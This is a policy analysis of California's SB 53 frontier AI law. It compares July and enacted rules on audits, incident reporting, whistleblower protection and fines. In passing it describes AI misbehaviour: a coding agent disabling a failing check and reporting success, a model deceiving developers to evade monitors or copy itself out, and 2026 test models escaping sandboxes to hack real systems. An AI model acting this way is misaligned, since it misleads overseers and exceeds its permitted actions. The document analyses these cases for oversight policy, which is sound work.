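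If the companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors three years before the July text of SB 53 would have required the first audits. This weakens the argument that companies could not find auditors to hire, but it doesn't show that the auditors will be good or that the companies will give them enough access.

The auditors' job may also be broader than the one in the July clause. The White House said they would "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), whereas SB 53's auditors would have checked only whether the company complied with its plan. The auditors may also start work before the companies have agreed on the standards to apply, because the deadline for hiring comes before the January 2027 deadlines for control standards and board reviews. This was one of the objections to requiring audits in California.

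The other large difference is legal force. Under the July text, a developer that refused to hire an auditor would have faced a civil penalty. A company that ignores a nonbinding accord breaks a promise to the White House, but courts cannot penalize it under the accord itself.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise of yearly outside audits enforceable in California. If a large frontier developer included the promise in its frontier AI framework, the act would require it to comply, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it did not. But the developer could later amend the framework to remove the promise.

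## Which safety incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Both the July text and the final text require developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, but the final text counts far fewer events as incidents. The July text included several kinds of early warning, such as the theft of a model or a model's first dangerous test result. Under the final text, most reports come only after someone has been hurt. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) rather than the Attorney General, and OES may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead.

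### The two definitions

The July column below is based on the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, and the last column is based on the enacted text.

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, tampering with them or theft of them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
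| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Reportable | Reportable, but "catastrophic risk" is narrower |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or any property damage or loss | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
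| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Models covered | Any foundation model | Frontier models |
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers |

Only the last row became broader, because smaller frontier developers now have to report too.

In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the bill had reduced "certain categories" of incident to "those that actually result in harm". That describes the changes on weights and loss of control, but not the rule on deception, which still requires no harm. The committee's list of changes also left out the Assembly's deletion of the threshold trigger, one of the five kinds of incident. Wiener didn't mention the deletion or any of the narrower triggers when he went through the amendments at the September hearing, according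 to the CalMatters transcript.

Under the September amendments, human-led hacking no longer counts as a catastrophic risk, so a developer probably does not have to report a deadly cyberattack in which its model only helped the attackers. The July text would have required a report.

Neither text makes clear whether developers must report smaller disasters. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills five people, its developer could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialized, since the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

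### Why stolen weights matter before anyone is hurt

A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights that took enormous amounts of computing to produce can be copied with only storage and a network connection. Someone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

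A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter dangerous questions, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests still gives some protection. But Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that although a stolen model probably still has some safeguards at first, anyone who fully controls it "can train those away".

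The final text does not require developers to report a stolen model between the theft and the first attack. Authorities have their best chance to prevent harm in that period, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. They could look for the thief, warn other developers how the thief got in, or alert companies that sell materials for making weapons.

Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on threats to civilisation, made this criticism when Newsom signed the bill. She told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure, which is what leads to injuries. Theft could also be a sign that a model had escaped human control.

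Neither Wiener nor the committee published a specific defence of the change. The committee attributed all the amendments to opposition concerns, and nobody at the September hearing mentioned stolen weights. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked the Legislature to "eliminate vague triggers", but in the excerpts of their letter in the committee's analysis, they did not single out weight theft, which was one of the clearer triggers.

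There were reasons to narrow the July clause somewhat. It covered any "unauthorized access", so it could have required a report when an engineer opened the wrong folder and copied nothing. It also applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, including old ones of little use to a criminal. The governor's working group had advised starting with a narrow list so that trivial reports did not distract from serious ones. But the Legislature could have met these objections by requiring reports only when someone copied or altered a frontier model's weights. Requiring a report only after an injury excludes the most serious thefts along with the trivial ones.

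It also makes the duty hard to apply, because the developer must learn that the theft led to an injury, and a criminal who uses a stolen model has good reason to hide where it came from. If investigators never connect the injury to the theft, the developer may never have to report the theft.

The act contains a second definition of a critical safety incident, in the Labor Code chapter on whistleblowers, which covers theft of model weights if it results in death, bodily injury or "damage to, or loss of, property". The drafters may have considered this wording for the reporting duty and then cut the part about property, or they may have failed to make the two definitions match. The broader definition helps determine which employees have special protection, but it does not require the company to report anything.

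### Loss of control and deception

The July text set no minimum for property damage. If a large developer lost control of an AI agent and it deleted one customer's files, the developer might have had to report the incident. That requirement was probably too broad, especially since neither the July text nor the September text defines "loss of control".

The final text is much narrower. Property damage alone counts only if it exceeds $1 billion, because a model that evades control and does that much damage meets the definition of a catastrophic risk. If a model escapes control and destroys $900 million worth of equipment without injuring anyone, the incident meets neither test. A minimum of, say, $1 million would have excluded the deleted files but still covered the destroyed equipment.

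The new condition on deception is easier to defend. AI models sometimes mislead their developers in minor ways. For example, a coding agent might disable a failing check and then report that its work passed. Under the July text, this could have been a critical safety incident if it happened in ordinary use, and a large company might have had thousands of such cases a year. The final text leaves out minor cases but still covers a model that, for example, hides its activity from monitors while it copies itself to an outside server.

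The developer has to decide whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. Still, this is now the only type of incident that can lead to a report before anyone is harmed. The California Legislature overlooked this type in a floor analysis that described reportable incidents as ones that "have materialized".

### Reaching a danger threshold

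The committee added the threshold trigger in July, in the same amendments that required developers to publish their thresholds. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached a threshold, whether or not they planned to release it.

The Assembly deleted the duty to report certain test results as safety incidents, though there were reasonable arguments for moving it to another part of the bill instead. "Incident" is an odd word for a test result, since nothing has gone wrong when a test finds what the developer was looking for. The duty might also have discouraged candour, because each developer sets its own thresholds and could have avoided reports by setting them higher or writing fewer of them.

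The deletion fits badly with a finding the Legislature added to the final text, that timely incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. None of the four remaining triggers covers the emergence of a capability. Each requires either harm, or deception that points to a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Deadlines

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, a deadline the September amendments left unchanged. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief plain description. The amendments added a requirement to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

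The trade groups objected to the deadline in both of their letters. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and should have more flexibility while it investigates. They repeated this complaint in September even though the final text addresses most of it by allowing a developer to file an amended report when it learns more. The form is also short, so a developer does not need to finish an investigation before it files.

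In July the Chamber of Commerce's coalition also said developers could not feasibly report incidents in systems that other companies had built from the developers' models. The deadline already gave developers some protection because it runs from the day they discover an incident, and a developer that never hears of one has not missed it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee added this rule in July after asking whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. It gave the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped to make a biological weapon. According to the committee, the developer would still have to send the state its ordinary report within 15 days.

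The narrower definitions also weakened the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose a terrorist group steals a model's weights and announces that it will use them in an attack the next day. Under the July text, the theft itself was an incident, so the developer had 24 hours to report it to the authorities. Read literally, the final text does not require that report, because the theft has not yet injured anyone. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but a legal deadline is meant to avoid relying on a company's good sense.

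### From the Attorney General to OES

OES coordinates California's response to disasters. Its reporting portal is on the pages of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the reports may go to people who know about computer security. On the page that introduces the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, OES invites both developers and members of the public to report incidents confidentially. Large frontier developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of risks from internal use of their models.

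In July, the committee's staff wrote that the police could respond faster than the Attorney General. In September, they wrote that the police could also respond faster than OES, although responding to emergencies is OES's job. They did not argue that this job makes OES a natural place to report an emergency.

Sending incident reports to OES instead of the Attorney General makes enforcement harder, because only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalty for failing to report an incident. OES may share the reports with state agencies, the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but does not have to. Before sharing them, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Under the July text, the Attorney General could share reports at his discretion, within the law.

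OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The July text gave the Attorney General the same choice. Members of the public are unlikely to know about a theft inside a company, but they may be the first to notice when a model does something dangerous to them.

Both texts exempt incident reports from the Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that the reports could contain information whose release would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

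From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed. This report will be the public's main source of information about incidents. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have written a similar report that also covered whistleblowers and audits. The Attorney General still reports separately on whistleblowers.

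OES will find it difficult to keep developers anonymous because there are so few of them. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area developers that met the bill's thresholds in 2025. If OES describes one loss of control that injured three people, readers may be able to work out whose model it was, so OES will have a reason to write very little. The bill's narrow definitions could also leave OES with no incidents to report even if model weights had been stolen several times.

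### How a federal rule can replace California's

The final text added a way for developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. It works in four steps.

1. OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must have incident-reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
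2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to OES.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as having met the state's incident-reporting rules. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks California law.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration. OES must also cancel the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

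The third step can make voluntary federal guidance binding. A company can normally ignore a guidance document without penalty, but it must follow the document once it has chosen that as its way of complying with SB 53.

The exemption applies only to incident reporting. A large frontier developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send OES its internal-use summaries. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI had asked Newsom for a much broader exemption, under which companies that followed federal or international frameworks would count as complying with state regulation in general.

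The arrangement could spare developers from reporting the same event twice under different rules, and the committee thought it might lead to a national standard. But the federal rule does not have to require any report to California. If a developer reports only to a federal agency, OES may never see the reports and may leave those incidents out of its yearly summary. The September amendments also made it easier for a federal rule to qualify. A rule that required developers to report weight theft only if someone was injured would match the final text, but would have been much weaker than the July version.

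### Three cases

#### A theft with no injuries

An intruder copies the weights of a large developer's unreleased frontier model in March. The company discovers the theft the next day, and nobody is hurt.

The July text gives the company 15 days to report the theft to the Attorney General, while the final text doesn't require it to tell the state. If someone uses the stolen model in September and injures a bystander, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, but the 15 days begin only when the company discovers the injury. The Office of Emergency Services might first hear of the theft more than six months after the company did.

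A company could still bind itself to report every theft of weights by promising to do so in its frontier AI framework.

#### A first biological-weapon threshold

A company tests a new model before release and finds that it can give a novice expert-level help with making a biological weapon. It is the company's first model to reach that threshold.

The July text would have required a company with revenue above $100 million to report this to the Attorney General within 15 days, but the final text does not count it as an incident. A company with over $500 million in revenue might mention the result in its next confidential summary to OES, if the finding is part of an assessment of internal use. It would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments if it released the model. A company with $300 million in revenue has neither duty, so the state might never learn of the result.

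The same difference would have applied to OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. OpenAI chose to announce that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks before the model's release. The July text would have required it to tell the Attorney General.

#### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests by their developers. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

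*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local) reports that California officials concluded the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The enacted definition supports that conclusion. No death or injury is known to have resulted, and nothing suggests losses of over $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception of the developer. Escaping a test environment to cheat might qualify, but OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The trigger fits Anthropic's four cases even less well, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them.

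The July text might well have covered some of these incidents. A model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems is arguably out of control, and any resulting property damage or loss would have been enough, including damage to intangible property such as data. Coverage would have depended on what each model did once inside, and on whether "loss of control" includes a model that attacks a real target because its developer accidentally connected it to the internet. A developer could have disputed both points, which the final text makes unnecessary.

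Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom was wrong to prefer a narrower law to the original bill, SB 1047. But the July version of SB 53 was also broader than the final law, and Wiener accepted the amendments that narrowed its list of incidents.

Newsom responded to the incidents in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An order from the governor alone cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, because that definition is part of a statute.

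### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version was stricter than SB 53 about incidents. It gave developers 72 hours to report events such as the theft or escape of a model if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet harmed anyone.

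That wording would have dealt with the main problem in both California texts. A developer would not have had to report an engineer opening the wrong folder, since that would not have increased the risk of a disaster, but it would probably have had to report a criminal copying a frontier model's weights. Tsalidis praised the New York bill for closing the loophole that California had left open.

However, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Because the amendments were modeled on SB 53, they probably removed the broader rule on stolen weights. Tsalidis's contrast between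 the states was fair when she made it, but it is unreliable for the New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main remaining difference is the reporting deadline, which is 15 days in California and three days in New York. The largest developers do business in both states, so they will have to meet New York's deadline for any incident that both laws cover, and California's longer deadline will make little practical difference in those cases.

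## How would violations come to light, and what would they cost?

With the audit requirement gone, the act gives nobody outside a developer the right to inspect its records. The state also cannot routinely read passages that a developer redacts from its published documents. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted versions, but SB 53 has no such clause, as the San Francisco Public Press pointed out. If a breach leaves no trace in public documents, the state will probably learn of it only from someone inside the company.

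The amendments reduced the number of insiders the act protects. They also replaced a graded scale of fines with a single maximum of $1 million, which lowered the maximum for the worst conduct and raised it for minor breaches.

### Who can safely speak up

The July text defined "employee" unusually broadly. It covered anyone who performed services for a large developer, expressly including corporate officers. It also covered contractors, freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisers and board members if they were involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk", according to the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed that month. Ordinary staff didn't need a safety role, so on the natural reading, a payroll clerk who found evidence of a hidden danger had the same protection as the head of safety.

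The final text of SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes contractors, other outsiders, and most of the company's own staff. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave members a list of changes that mentioned the exclusion of contractors but not of most staff.

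The table shows who could report a catastrophic risk under each text without fear of retaliation. A red-teamer attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

| Person | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity tester employed by a developer with $2 billion in revenue | Protected | Protected |
| Payroll clerk at the same company | Protected | Not protected by the act |
| Freelance red-teamer working on catastrophic risk there | Protected | Not protected by the act |
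| Board member involved in managing catastrophic risk there | Protected | Not protected, unless also a covered employee |
| Biosecurity tester employed by a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue | Not protected by the act | Protected |

The act does not define "responsible". A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who guards model weights probably does too. A programmer who helps train models and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring is a harder case. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, but they can do so with a poster that doesn't specify which jobs are covered. An employee might not learn whether she was protected until a court decided her case.

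The July text also covered outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. The developer could not use a contract to stop such a firm or its staff from taking evidence of a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The clause did not ban retaliation against the firm, so a developer could still have declined to renew its contract. The final text has no equivalent clause, and the committee acknowledged in September that red-teamers and auditors would have no whistleblower protection.

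The losses matter because outsiders do some of the testing and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. But many of those contractors have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the July text expressly included only those who do.

### Why the group shrank

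Companies objected to this part of the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had asked Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if too many people were protected, more of them would abuse the protection. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrower definition "concerning".

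The whistleblower protections threaten trade secrets less than they might seem to. Both texts protect reports only if they are made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the whistleblower or the power to investigate. The reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before sharing the reports with other parts of government. A lawsuit could still publicly embarrass a company that retaliates against a whistleblower.

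In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected to calling contractors "employees", because this might cause disputes later about their legal status. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The Legislature adopted a new term but left contractors out of it, so the objection to the word "employees" doesn't explain why contractors lost their protection.

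Neither text would have protected an employee who went to a journalist. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that people leaving the company risked losing their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. SB 53 stops a developer from using such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but does not stop it from using one to prevent public criticism.

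### What a whistleblower may report

Both texts protect reports that the developer has broken the act. They also protect reports of danger, but the July text required only that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk", while under the amended text the activities must, because of such a risk, endanger public health or safety in a way that is "specific and substantial".

A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so "substantial" adds little, but "specific" may add more. An employee who has watched a model produce working instructions for a nerve agent can point to a specific danger. An employee who believes the safety team is too small to catch such output may have trouble doing so.

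The reference to public health or safety also seems to exclude purely financial disasters. An unsupervised model that could steal $2 billion from a bank's customers poses a catastrophic risk under the act's definition, but it might not endanger anyone's health or safety. The company could argue that an employee who warned the Attorney General about it was not protected, unless the company had broken the act.

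Under both texts, a whistleblower needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake.

A covered employee can also report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, and a table in the article shows no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper relied on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which do require harm. But the whistleblower chapter uses that list to define which employees are covered, not what they may report. An employee responsible for preventing a deadly loss of control, for example, can report a catastrophic danger before the loss of control happens. When the newspaper asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected reports made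 before any harm, he said, "I think it would be before or after," and the enacted wording supports him.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage. That overstates the burden, because the employee needs reasonable grounds, not proof. The scale of harm is still an obstacle, though. A flaw that an employee expects to kill ten people is not a catastrophic risk under either text, so she must rely on other laws or show that the company has broken the act.

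### Was existing law enough?

In a September letter reproduced in the Legislature's last Assembly floor analysis, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for one industry. They wrote that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal acts. They thought illegality was a clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is risky.

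Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees not covered by the bill's own whistleblower provisions. A payroll clerk who finds that her company has concealed a reportable incident can therefore go to the authorities under section 1102.5.

The best answer to the trade groups is that dangerous conduct may be legal. The Secure AI Project and other supporters made this point in July, quoting the governor's working group. For example, a developer's staff might find that a new model can sometimes disable the software that monitors it. If the company's framework did not cover this, the company might be able to keep using the model internally without breaking any law. A covered employee could report the danger if it was serious enough to meet the act's test.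 A programmer with no safety role could not rely on SB 53, and might have no illegal act to report under the ordinary law.

The other laws that the trade groups cited do little to fill this gap. The groups described Section 6310 of the Labor Code as protecting reports of unsafe working conditions, but the people most at risk from a frontier model are mostly outside the developer's offices. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act is mainly about corporate fraud. The groups said it protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but a few lines later in their letter they objected that the almost identical phrase in SB 53 was "inherently subjective".

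Whistleblower laws in other dangerous industries also usually cover hazards that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that the federal laws protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards whether or not anyone has broken the law. California's law on health care also protects people who report unsafe conditions. These examples count against the trade groups' argument and Wiener's remark that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about unsafe but lawful practices.

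SB 53 also narrowed the gap by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to break a promise in its safety framework. The working group's example of dangerous but lawful conduct was a company that releases a model without following its safety policy. Any employee of a large frontier developer can now report such a breach under ordinary whistleblower law. The gap is wider at smaller frontier developers, which do not need a framework, and for contractors, whom the ordinary law may not cover.

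### Smaller companies and smaller models

Wiener told the September hearing that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to the CalMatters transcript. The Labor Code chapter does cover dangers from any foundation model, however little computing went into it, but only if the employer is a frontier developer, a limit Wiener did not mention.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover employees of a company that has never begun training a model above the compute threshold, even if those employees discover something alarming.

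The amendments did extend the protections to companies with less revenue. The July text's ban on retaliation applied only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, while the final text's ban has no revenue threshold. Safety staff at a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue gained protection. At a developer with $300 million, safety staff kept their protection, but employees in other jobs and the contractors working on catastrophic risk lost theirs.

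### If the company retaliates

The rules for bringing a retaliation claim barely changed, and they favour the employee. If a company fires a safety researcher after she reports a concern to the Attorney General, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than hers, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

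An employee who sues the company can ask the court for a temporary order against it while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage her colleagues from asserting their own rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the whistleblower has accused. The July text had the same system but also opened it to the safety contractors.

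From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

### From four ceilings to one

The July text set the maximum fine according to whether the developer knew it was breaking the act and whether the breach created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The final text has a single maximum, and the amount of the fine up to that maximum depends on "the severity of the violation".

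| Kind of breach | July maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first breach and pay nothing | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

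The amendments lowered the maximum civil penalty only for repeat offenders who knowingly put people in danger. For every other kind of breach, the maximum stayed the same or rose. The committee described the change as "reducing the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million", which is true only of the highest figure in the bill.

A developer with $2 billion in revenue might break the act four times in two years.

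1. In January it releases a model and forgets to publish the transparency report until ten days later. Nobody is in danger. Under the July text, late publication counts as a correction, so the company would pay nothing for a first breach of this kind. The final text allows a fine of up to $1 million, although a court should set a far smaller one for such a minor lapse.
2. In April its staff mistakenly skip a biological-weapons test that the safety plan requires. The company releases a model that can give novices expert-level help with such a weapon. The July maximum is $100,000, because the company did not know about the breach. The final maximum is $1 million.
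3. In September the staff run the test on the next model, and the result is bad. The executives know that the plan forbids a release, but they release the model anyway. The maximum is $1 million under both texts.
4. The following year they knowingly do the same thing with another model. The July maximum is now $10 million, while the final maximum is still $1 million.

If each episode counts as one violation, the company faces a maximum total penalty of $11.1 million under the July text and $4 million under the final text. The last breach accounts for $10 million of the July total. Without that breach, the maximum would be higher under the final text, at $3 million compared with $1.1 million under the July text.

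The final text's single ceiling lets the Attorney General seek a large fine for a dangerous mistake without proving that the company knew it was breaking the act. The July text required that proof for any fine above $100,000, and most of the evidence would have been inside the company. But the Legislature could have removed this requirement and still kept a higher maximum for companies that repeat a dangerous breach on purpose.

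The $1 million fine is a maximum, and a court that imposed it for a forgotten upload would be ignoring the instruction to consider severity. The trade groups left this out when they complained that the final text "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", and Wiener spoke loosely at the hearing of "a penalty of $1 million per violation". But the trade groups had reason to complain about minor breaches. Under the July text, a first minor breach would have gone unpunished. The groups asked for more time to correct mistakes, but the final text has no exception for a first breach.

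The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company breaks three promises in its framework when it releases one model, the Attorney General could argue for three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million. The company would presumably answer that it made one bad decision and so committed one violation.

### Would these fines deter anyone?

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every four and a half hours. If breaking its framework let it release a popular model a week early, the extra sales could easily exceed the fine. The July maximum of $10 million is less than two days of the company's revenue, so it would not have been a great deterrent either. New York's legislature set higher fines in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, with up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before amendments brought the act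 closer to SB 53.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message, because companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply" without one. She may be exaggerating, since several companies published safety plans before the law required them to. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might also cost it more than the fine, if it lost customers or worried investors.

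### The figure of "$20,000 per life"

The San Francisco Public Press incorrectly described $1 million as the maximum penalty for causing an event that injures or kills 50 people, and calculated that this comes to $20,000 per life.

SB 53 fines a developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. It does not fine a developer for causing a disaster, so one that did everything the act required would owe no fine even if its model helped terrorists kill 500 people. A developer that broke its framework could owe $1 million even if nobody was hurt. Fines for separate violations can add up, so a developer that broke several rules before a disaster that killed 51 people could owe more than $20,000 per death.

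The $20,000 figure is also a poor measure of what the amendments changed. The July version already set a maximum of $1 million for a first knowing and dangerous breach, so the same calculation would have given the same result. It would have given $200,000 only for a repeated breach.

The calculation would suit SB 1047 better, since that bill tied penalties to the harm a model caused. Under SB 53, the victims of a disaster would have to seek compensation through ordinary lawsuits. The act gives them no new claim, but it preserves any they already have because it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

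### Who can enforce the act

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, as in the July text. A rival company, a local prosecutor or a watchdog group can complain to him but cannot bring the case. Staff estimated before the final vote that the Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars for enforcement, depending on how many cases the Attorney General pursued. A single court dispute over what a safety test showed could use up much of that money.

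Smaller frontier developers do not face this fine. The Attorney General might try to use a more general statute against them, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, though SB 53 does not mention that option.

An employee can enforce the ban on retaliation in court herself, whatever the company's revenue. If a small frontier developer fires a safety researcher for revealing that it hid a deadly incident, she can sue, but the Attorney General cannot seek the act's penalty for hiding the incident.

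Even for large frontier developers, the final penalty clause is narrower than the July version, which applied to any violation of the chapter. The final clause lists particular breaches, and the list omits the duty to keep the full version of a redacted document for five years. A developer that destroyed the full version early would break the law but apparently would not owe a fine. The gap is small, but the destroyed document might be the best evidence of a more serious breach.

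### The ban on local rules

The act also overrides any city or county law adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The September amendments added this clause to the July text.

The bill overrides only local rules that are specifically about frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. San Francisco could not require a frontier developer to tell the city about stolen model weights, even though the state no longer requires a report unless someone is hurt. The city could still regulate noise from a data centre or its own police's use of AI. The Legislature can also still pass stricter state laws.

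The clause spares developers from following different rules in different cities. That is a reasonable aim, since a model released in one city is normally available in all of them. The committee did not name any city that had adopted or proposed such a rule, so the immediate effect was probably small. But the ban prevents cities from filling the gaps that the other amendments opened.

The act also does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the attorney general would still have to persuade a court.

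### Complaints in 2026

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its complaint illustrates how the two penalty scales could work in practice. The Attorney General's office would not tell the journalist Beatrice Nolan whether it was investigating.

If OpenAI did break its framework, the final text allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A sincere belief that it had complied would not excuse the breach, though a court might consider the violation less severe because of it.

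Under the July text, that belief could have reduced the maximum fine to a hundredth of that amount. Unless the Attorney General could show that OpenAI knew the belief was wrong, the breach would probably have counted as unknowing, with a maximum fine of $100,000 if the release created a material risk and $10,000 if it did not. In the second case, OpenAI could have avoided a first fine by correcting the breach within 30 days of a notice. The September amendments therefore made larger fines possible in disputes like this one.

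State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack, one of the test incidents of summer 2026, so on their reading the company cannot be fined for not reporting it. The Attorney General could still ask whether the escape showed that OpenAI had violated its own framework, for example by breaking a promise about how it isolates models during tests. He would need to know what happened inside the company, and the people best placed to tell him might include contractors whom the final text does not protect.

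## Which of industry's requests were granted?

Judging by their written requests, companies and trade groups got much of what they wanted on how much developers must publish and on who can widen the law. They got little on enforcement, and companies lost a concession there that they had won in July. The higher revenue threshold, one of the biggest changes to the bill's coverage, was contrary to what the main trade groups had asked for.

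### The three letters

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote to Wiener on 12 July 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced their letter in its July analysis. The letter covers the 8 July version of the bill. It does not mention audits, danger thresholds or dollar amounts for the fines, because the committee added these four days after the letter. The groups described their comments as initial views and expected that amendments could solve the problems. They also admitted that companies disagreed on some points, and warned the Legislature against giving any company a competitive advantage.

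Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, set out the company's requests in a letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August, 18 days before the Appropriations Committee amended the bill. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), discussed California's rules for frontier models in general and did not mention SB 53 by name.

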